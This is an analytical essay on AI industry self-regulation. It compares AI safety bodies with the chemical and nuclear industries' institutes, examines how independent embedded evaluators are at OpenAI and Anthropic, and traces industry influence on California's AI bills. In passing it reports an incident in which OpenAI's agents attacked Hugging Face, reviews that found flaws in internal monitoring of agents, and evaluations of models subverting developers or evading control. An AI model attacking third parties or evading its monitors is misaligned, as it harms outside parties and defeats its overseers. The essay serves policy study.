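The study can't fully rule out other explanations, because companies chose whether to join. Members may also have improved in ways the database doesn't measure, such as preventing accidents. But *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) had a similar result. It compared statistically similar factories and estimated that taking part raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

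Members of such a programme may do too little because each bears only part of the harm its neglect causes. Suppose neglecting safety saves a company 10 but damages public trust in a group of ten companies, which together lose 50. If they share the loss equally, the neglectful company loses only 5 and comes out 5 ahead. But if all ten neglect safety, each saves 10 and loses 50. Any penalty above 5 would make neglect unprofitable, provided that somebody could detect it. Responsible Care had neither reliable detection nor a credible penalty in the years that King and Lenox studied. From the mid-2000s, the association required outside certification of members' management systems.

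### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies faced the same problem after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. Joseph Rees's book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

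Every company that operated a nuclear plant joined the institute. It sent teams to each plant, usually for about two weeks, to watch people at work and inspect equipment and records. The teams included staff from other companies' plants, who knew what good practice looked like and could take ideas home. The institute then rated the plant and disclosed the ratings at a yearly meeting of chief executives, so an executive whose plant was badly run had to face the others, whose businesses it endangered.

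The companies also faced financial and legal consequences. Their mutual insurer required membership of the institute and took its ratings into account when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could fine an operator or shut down its plant, so a company that ignored private criticism from its peers risked much harsher treatment from the government.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute's peer pressure depended on that support. The institute's inspectors had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote to the owner's board of directors about management's failures, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

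Safety improved during these years. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. How much the institute contributed is uncertain, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period and there were no non-members to compare with. The system also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel.

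The institute achieved this while keeping its ratings and reports confidential, partly so that staff would speak openly to inspectors. A campaign group sued the NRC for copies of some reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them because the institute had supplied them voluntarily. Confidential inspection can evidently work when a regulator with the power to act can see the results, but without such a regulator, publication is one of the few ways to give a bad result consequences.

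### Which conditions do AI bodies meet?

The two industries differed in who inspected the members, what happened to members that performed badly, and whether a company could decline to join. The table compares both industries with the main arrangements in AI.

| | Membership | Money | Access | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Six developers | Members' fees | No inspections | Guidance | No published penalty |
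| **Partnership on AI** | Companies, nonprofits and others | Companies and foundations | No inspections | Guidance and case studies | None |
| **US testing centre** | Five developers, by agreement | Federal budget | Developer grants it | Some results | None |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Developers that agree | British government | Developer grants it | Some results | None |
| **June 2026 order** | Volunteers | Federal budget | Up to 30 days | Framework and tests secret | None in the order |
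| **Responsible Care in the 1990s** | Trade association members | Members' fees | Self-assessment | Members' reports | Expulsion, unused |
| **Nuclear institute** | Every operator | Members' fees | Inspections of every plant | Confidential ratings | Insurance costs, peers and a regulator |

Much like nuclear companies, AI developers can all be affected by one company's accident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, senators considered rules for the whole industry. But AI developers' interests are less closely tied, because a developer can win customers from a competitor that has an accident. Unlike AI developers, electricity companies in the 1980s mostly served separate territories and could often recover the cost of safety from their customers with state commissions' approval.

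Antitrust law is also still an obstacle. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety standards, and the FTC's chairman replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

AI companies partly meet the condition of outside inspection. Government institutes test their models, and some companies now have evaluators working inside them, but testing a model gives little evidence of how well a company is run. The White House accord could add to this inspection. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the signatories agreed, at a later meeting with officials, to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates make a broken promise easier to notice, though the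 companies still choose their auditors.

Participation is far from universal. Meta belongs to the Forum but was not among the five developers that had agreements with the American testing centre in May, while xAI has an agreement but does not belong to the Forum. In November, ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a "Paris call" with Canada and five other governments and accepted some independent testing. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that nobody had explained how to enforce the call.

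The largest gap is the lack of sanctions. None of these AI bodies can fine a developer, raise its insurance costs or refer it to an American regulator with the power to stop a release. In this they resemble Responsible Care. The European AI Office has legal powers, but the American bodies don't complement it by acting as its inspectors, the way the nuclear institute complemented the NRC.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have proposed a stronger body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work in September 2026 and that the companies' model is FINRA, the self-regulator of the American securities industry. FINRA meets many of the nuclear institute's conditions. Securities firms that deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises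 it.

By late September, the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for an AI safety organization no longer included a role for the government. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to find consensus within the industry first, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relayed a report by The Information. Drawing on the same source, 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang opposed new rules. This complicates the view that companies offer self-regulation to avoid the state, since three companies had asked for government involvement and two others had helped to prevent it.

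The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set qualifications for auditors and rules for reporting incidents. It would also define how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments. That could prevent disputes like the one over OpenAI's cybersecurity rules. But if member developers controlled the authority, the power to interpret a commitment would pass from one developer to a group of developers with similar interests.

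The authority's choice of advisers raises the question of co-optation more directly. The founders reportedly considered Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the American testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. 李 adds that the organisers had not yet approached some of the candidates. Advisers might make the authority stricter if they could publish their objections and refer violations to a regulator. If they had only an advisory title, their appointment would be an example of what Selznick called formal co-optation.

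## How independent are the evaluators whom the companies let in?

The proposed Standards Authority does not exist yet, so each developer negotiates separately with the evaluators it lets in. Without uniform rules, evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The companies have given evaluators much more access since 2023, but have been slower to give up control over what the evaluators examine and publish.

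### From finished models to desks inside the company

METR began as a project called ARC Evals, which tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. The testers wrote that they could not reliably judge the model's risks until they had experimented on the final version and trained it further themselves. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* later described METR's early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as informal pilots, in which the companies gave it some non-public access and free computing credits but made no formal commitments. METR wanted to correct the belief that it officially oversaw the developers and would warn everyone if it saw something alarming.

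By 2025, outsiders could test models at an earlier stage. OpenAI gave assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as release candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Developers still decided when to call in assessors, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) left them to choose the timing and depth of assessment most likely to produce useful results.

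In early 2026, METR assessed whole companies instead of single products. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer provided its most capable internal model and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. For its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR read the full version of an Anthropic report and assessed the redactions in the public version. Readers couldn't see the redacted passages, but they had an outsider's opinion on whether Anthropic had good reason to remove them.

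METR then began working on the companies' premises. One of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did similar work at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI accompanied them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, unlike in some earlier evaluations.

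OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The exercise therefore probably made OpenAI's systems safer, but it gave the public little way to check by how much.

### Six days at OpenAI

During the same weeks, METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described the conditions of their work in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI first planned to have them on its premises for two days at the end of July. It invited them back for two days in early August to clarify how it had assembled the data, and for two more in mid-August, when it gave them a fuller set of records.

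OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent another attack. The day before the first visit, METR had published a proposal to give outside investigators of serious incidents broader access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

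The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They also stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. This statement, which the monitoring review lacked, helps readers judge how much the redactions matter.

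OpenAI's feedback went beyond confidentiality, and in response the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, as well as making corrections. In a footnote, they explained that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims.

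This footnote is the clearest evidence that an evaluator's wish to be invited back can influence its work. It doesn't show that the investigators hid anything serious, and their account of the attack was unflattering to OpenAI. But readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR had not needed OpenAI's goodwill.

Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the restrictions on the investigation. One compared it to an earlier investigation of Altman that the commenter considered close to a cover-up. Another also found the limits surprising, but pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back when their access proved insufficient. The second reader has the better argument about OpenAI's conduct, because a company trying to hide the incident would have had little reason to supply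 more evidence. But OpenAI decided whether to allow the return visits, and a less cooperative company could have stopped after two days.

### The two programmes of autumn 2026

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, went much further. Anthropic's employees can share information with the six METR researchers as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs it.

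According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), when Anthropic redacts part of a METR report, METR may publicly describe the redaction and say whether it was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

Only METR has these rights. Anthropic is building a system with three tiers of evaluator:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
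2. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
3. Evaluators in the highest tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

Anthropic says that evaluators of the most advanced models need expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. SecureBio's arrangement doesn't yet include that freedom. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. This is partly reasonable, because a newcomer could misread a test result or expose a secret by accident. But it also gives new evaluators who hope to publish later reports without approval a reason to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic in their first.

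OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, sets no common level of access for its four evaluators, and each has a different task. Apollo Research will test four claims about whether OpenAI's models have tried, or have learned, to subvert their developers' intentions. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire will study what happens inside models while OpenAI trains them.

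Apollo and Transluce have disclosed enough of their terms to compare with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size or length** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Information relevant to four agreed claims, for specific models and periods | A handful of models, selected internal tests, and records of earlier runs |
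| **Conversations** | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest others | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| **Redactions** | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| **Other limits on publication** | No veto by Anthropic | Employees' statements need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

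Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, found the terms for METR and Goodfire vaguer. OpenAI promised METR "agreed access" without defining it, and acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than one METR had proposed in October. Goodfire will have "deep access", a similarly vague phrase.

The ban on discussing internal models is the most serious limit on Transluce. Developers use some models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them. One of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face was internal. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in an internal model, it could not publish the result and would have to hope that OpenAI's leaders acted on it.

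The agreement at least gives Transluce a way to reach people who can act. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organisation's complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The committee can delay a release, so a private warning to it could do more good than a heavily redacted public report, but the public may never learn whether the committee listened.

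### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

In September, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators and welcomed the programme, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI cited the White House accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

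Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An ordinary employee would be able to talk to colleagues and read Slack. Von Arx argued that conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

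OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learned informally.

The reply is only partly convincing. No binding standard exists, and it may be sensible to start with a short pilot before giving outsiders free access to the company. But OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to know what "employee-like" meant when Altman promised it. Anthropic had also given it an example to follow by publishing the outline of its agreement with METR a month earlier. OpenAI could still keep the promise in 2027, when it intends to give Transluce broader and deeper access, although the two have not settled the details.

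### How evaluators can become dependent

Neither programme gives an evaluator a legal right to stay. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has arranged to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This reduces OpenAI's power somewhat, because publication gives it a reason to refuse fewer requests.

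From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These developers could still replace an auditor they disliked, but they would have to hire another. A compliance audit may also be much narrower than METR's work at Anthropic, which includes judging whether the company's view of its risks is correct.

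The companies choose individual people as well as organisations. Each member of Transluce's embedded staff needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had rejected someone for being a security risk or for being too critical. Publishing the number of rejections and the general reason for each would help without identifying anyone.

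Leaks are a concern. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they obtained nothing sensitive. It also works inside two companies that compete fiercely. To protect Anthropic's secrets, the six METR researchers there work separately even from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. As a result, METR can't easily use what it learns at one developer to spot a weakness at another. According to Reuters, the talks with both companies also covered tighter controls, such as having employees watch embedded evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

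Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, such a clause could amount to a veto, even when the developer has promised editorial independence. Anthropic's narrow categories are therefore an important concession, though they still allowed the heavy redactions in METR's October assessment.

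Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer said that the team had switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo could publish this if the logs confirmed it, but without logs it would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

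The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But employees are most useful to an evaluator when they know something the records don't show, and in those cases Apollo would need the company's help. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This makes it hard for an employee to raise a concern without OpenAI finding out.

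OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR, which the researchers denied. If the accusation was true, OpenAI enforced a duty of confidentiality that most employers would enforce. But even then, the dismissals might lead employees with safety concerns to avoid METR's researchers, including when company policy allows the conversation. A promise of access is of little use if staff are afraid to talk, so evaluators need clear written rules on what staff can tell them.

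Developers have less influence over METR through money than through these controls. METR once accepted donations from individual employees of AI companies. Barnes said in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR excluded senior decision-makers and kept such donations below half of its funding. METR has since replaced this rule with a ban, which it restates in *Why donate?*. Few organisations in the field have given up this source of money, which is an obvious one because many of the people most worried about AI risk work at these companies.

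METR's free computing credits are small compared with its donations. It used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation, less than 1% of its recent fundraising. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, which pays for its computing but not its staff. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies also have a joint business group.

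Job prospects may influence evaluators more than donations do. Barnes wrote that METR's growth depended on hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that AI companies' rapidly rising pay made this harder. An evaluator who might apply for a job at Anthropic in two years has a personal reason to stay on good terms with the company, whatever METR's policies on donations. Banning evaluators from joining a company for a long time after evaluating it would reduce this temptation, but it would also make them harder to recruit.

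Ownership creates a similar problem for whole organisations. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, so they have no shareholders who could profit from selling them to a developer. Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, which can have owners. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, already has investors. They include Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, which joined a $50 million investment in 2025. Anthropic's investment gives Goodfire little reason to flatter OpenAI, but it would matter a great deal if Goodfire evaluated Anthropic.

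The hope of future access affects every evaluator, including those that refuse money, and it can influence what they write without any threat from a developer. Transluce will write its pilot report while waiting for a larger assessment in 2027. SecureBio will finish its review knowing that Anthropic will then consider expanding its access.

METR's experience with Anthropic is the best evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and still be invited back. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report. Only five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. In November, NPR reported that a recent report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development had raised concerns across the field. NPR was probably referring to METR's October assessment. These are early results, from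 a period when the Senate and the press were paying close attention. They suggest that METR remains willing to publish unwelcome findings from inside the company, even though it has little power over the terms on which it works.

### How bank examiners differ

Anthropic compares its programme to the supervision of large banks, where government examiners work inside the bank because the bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect. The reason for embedding evaluators is the same, but they do not have the same powers as bank examiners.

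In the United States, federal law lets examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank that obstructs them may be committing a crime. If they find unsafe practices, the agency can order the bank to stop, impose fines and remove executives. METR can do none of these things at Anthropic. If an Anthropic manager declined to answer a question, METR could only ask someone else or report the refusal.

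The law also reduces some of the ways bank examiners could depend on banks. Banks pay fees to the Comptroller's office, but they can't withhold them over an examiner's conclusions. A senior examiner must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have recently supervised. Large banks are also examined by far more people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still preferred the arrangement to having nobody inside. A small team could examine a few narrow questions well, but the absence of reported problems in other areas would be very weak evidence that there were none.

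METR's freedom to publish is one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential, so customers and investors can't read them.

Legal powers do not guarantee independence either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described a culture of excessive deference, and one interviewee said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job, which is half the length of Transluce's pilot. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, who had identified many of its problems but had not forced it to fix them quickly enough. AI evaluators given similar powers would still need managers willing to use those powers.

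### What the evaluators asked for

The evaluators had proposed their own terms before the companies announced theirs. Apollo Research published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September, the day its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the Senate. The principles centre on assessing specific claims and publishing the results. A developer might claim, for example, that its monitoring would detect a model plotting to evade control. The evaluator would examine the evidence and report whether it supported the claim.

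This method makes it harder for a company to pass off a friendly visit as an endorsement of its safety, because readers can see what the evaluator checked and the evaluator has to reach a conclusion about it. But its value depends heavily on who chooses the claims. A dangerous problem outside those claims might go unexamined, and a developer could steer the assessment towards claims it expected the evaluator to confirm.

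In related posts, Apollo argued that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. It said the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo also wanted deep and persistent access so that evaluators could follow a model through training. According to Reuters, METR made compatible demands in October, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A group of evaluators also published an open letter saying that developers should not embed organisations that do other significant business with them.

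Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives it some independence. Apollo will assess four specific claims and publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer. It did not get the same access as an employee, and four months is a short time to follow the development of a model. OpenAI can also withhold information on the grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

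Apollo could have refused to start until OpenAI met all of its principles. It would have kept its standards but learned nothing about OpenAI's training, and OpenAI might have found a less demanding evaluator. By accepting, Apollo gained evidence that no other outsider had, but it also gained a stake in getting a second agreement. Readers can at least judge its agreements with OpenAI against the principles it published.

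## How do the companies shape the laws that bind them?

OpenAI and Apollo settled the terms of their pilot between themselves. A law could set such terms for every developer, but developers also help shape the law. Much of this help is legitimate, since legislators need to understand a technology before they regulate it. It becomes regulatory capture when it steers the rules away from the public interest. To tell the two apart, it helps to compare what a company asked for with what ended up in the law, then judge whether the change left the public worse off.

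### Which channels do companies use?

Companies do most of their lobbying in private. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, therefore interviewed policy experts who had seen it from government, academia and civil society, mostly in the United States. They showed the experts a table of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. These were the most common answers:

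| Channel | Interviews (out of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Management of information | 9 |
| Intellectual or social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. For example, one expert believed that companies set the agenda for regulation when they announced their own safety practices, such as Anthropic's RSP. A former congressional staffer said that companies also prefer to argue about technical details, because they know them better than officials do.

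The experts worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The numbers show how many experts considered a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The table may have prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through referrals and did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies' own account is missing.

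In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of influence and looked for them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms fall into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The team chose 25 of the articles at random from news stories they had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits, between late 2023 and early 2025.

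Two researchers read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they found. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on.

The final count was 249 instances. Influence over knowledge and public debate was the most common group, followed by evasion of the law, which included disputed interpretations of privacy, copyright and antitrust law. About half the articles included an argument justifying the companies' conduct. The most common argument, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

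The results depended heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the stories the team collected but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. This doesn't mean that companies rarely lobby, because Reuters can report a lawsuit or an executive's speech on the day it happens, while a private meeting with an official may never become news. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed knew about such meetings, and they ranked advocacy near the top.

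Birhane and colleagues also use a broad idea of capture. Their list of mechanisms includes exaggerating what a technology can do, which need not affect any law, and disregarding existing laws, which is different from influencing them. They urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. It also can't show that any of the listed mechanisms changed a rule.

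### Safety research as an argument against rules

Some of the arguments companies use to set the agenda come from safety research. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) compares this form of pre-emption to backburning, in which firefighters use a controlled fire to stop an uncontrolled one.

Their clearest example is testing models for dangerous capabilities. Developers say their tests are rigorous enough to support their voluntary safety frameworks. But OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent", and Amodei argued in 2024 that its immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and companies then pay for more research to improve the tests, while the voluntary frameworks remain in place.

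The two claims are compatible. A test may be good enough to make a company more cautious but too crude for a court to use. Amodei was also objecting to prescriptive laws, and a legislature could address that objection by writing a flexible one. The argument becomes a way to delay regulation if a company never explains what evidence would be good enough.

Yew and Judge also warn that officials may mistake a safety technique for compliance. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, trains a model by having AI systems judge whether its answers follow a set of written principles. An archive unit of the European Parliament wrote that this "ensures" that the AI follows the rules. Such training can fail, so officials would still need to check how the model behaves.

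Yew and Judge don't argue that these techniques are useless, or that companies invented them to avoid regulation. Their evidence, largely public documents, shows that companies made the arguments, but not that the arguments changed anyone's vote.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that companies give regulators little research through one official channel, which is surprising if companies draw power from technical knowledge. When an American agency proposes a rule or requests information, anyone can send it a written comment. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

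Comments from universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work. More than half of the commenters did so at least once, and only ten of the 38 commenters who made over half of these citations were businesses. But when businesses cited their own research, they mostly cited papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

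These results are weak evidence that companies lack an information advantage. Tran and colleagues counted the sources each comment cited but left out any reports attached to it. A developer's most valuable information may be unpublished test results, which it can describe without citing anything. The business category also included many companies that don't develop advanced AI. Many of the 40 proposals and requests had not led to a rule, so the researchers couldn't test whether agencies followed the comments with the most evidence.

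### California's safety bills

A bill's successive drafts are better evidence of influence because they show what changed and when. In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take steps to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

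In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators it would support the bill only if they amended it. It objected to penalties for developers whose models had not yet harmed anyone, and to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. In August the legislature removed the agency and restricted most penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although it wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

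Other requests were less successful. Yew and Judge report that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. The legislature passed the bill without a general exemption for them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. The companies' opposition probably influenced him, but prominent academics and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill.

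Newsom then asked a group of academics to recommend a different approach. Their 2025 report emphasised transparency, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53. A draft from that summer would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, and Newsom signed it later that month.

| | SB 1047 before the August amendments | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
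|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety standard** | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm | "Reasonable care" | Follow the company's own published framework |
| **Ability to shut a model down** | Required | Required | Not required |
| **Outside audits** | Yearly | Yearly | None |
| **Penalties** | Possible before any harm | Mostly after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, even without harm |

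OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. SB 53 granted only a small part of this, by letting state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's own incident-reporting rule.

The most important difference between the two bills is that SB 53 lets the developer write most of the safety standard itself, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The leading companies had already published safety frameworks, so SB 53 largely required them to continue. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this kind of law because it adds little to their burden and forces competitors to match them.

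SB 53 does, however, let the state fine a developer that breaks its own framework. Previously, the developer risked only its reputation. A $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, but a public finding that it broke the law could hurt it more.

These drafts show that Anthropic influenced SB 1047, but not that it captured California's legislature. Some of the changes may have improved the bill. Courts already know how to apply "reasonable care", for example, while nobody knew what would count as "reasonable assurance" about a new kind of AI model. The removal of audits from SB 53 is more worrying, because it left the state to rely largely on what developers report about themselves and what their employees disclose.

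### Who pays California's auditors?

Other California bills returned to outside checks, building on an older idea. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposes that governments require companies to buy oversight from private regulators. The government would regulate those regulators so that they served the public. Supporters hope competition would attract money and skilled people to a job that governments struggle to do.

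Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 with a similar design. The state's attorney general would recognise private organisations that could certify AI models, after reviewing each organisation's plan for assessing risks. As introduced, the bill also gave the developer of a certified model a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. A certificate could therefore have saved a developer a great deal of money, giving it a reason to seek certification but also to look for a lenient certifier.

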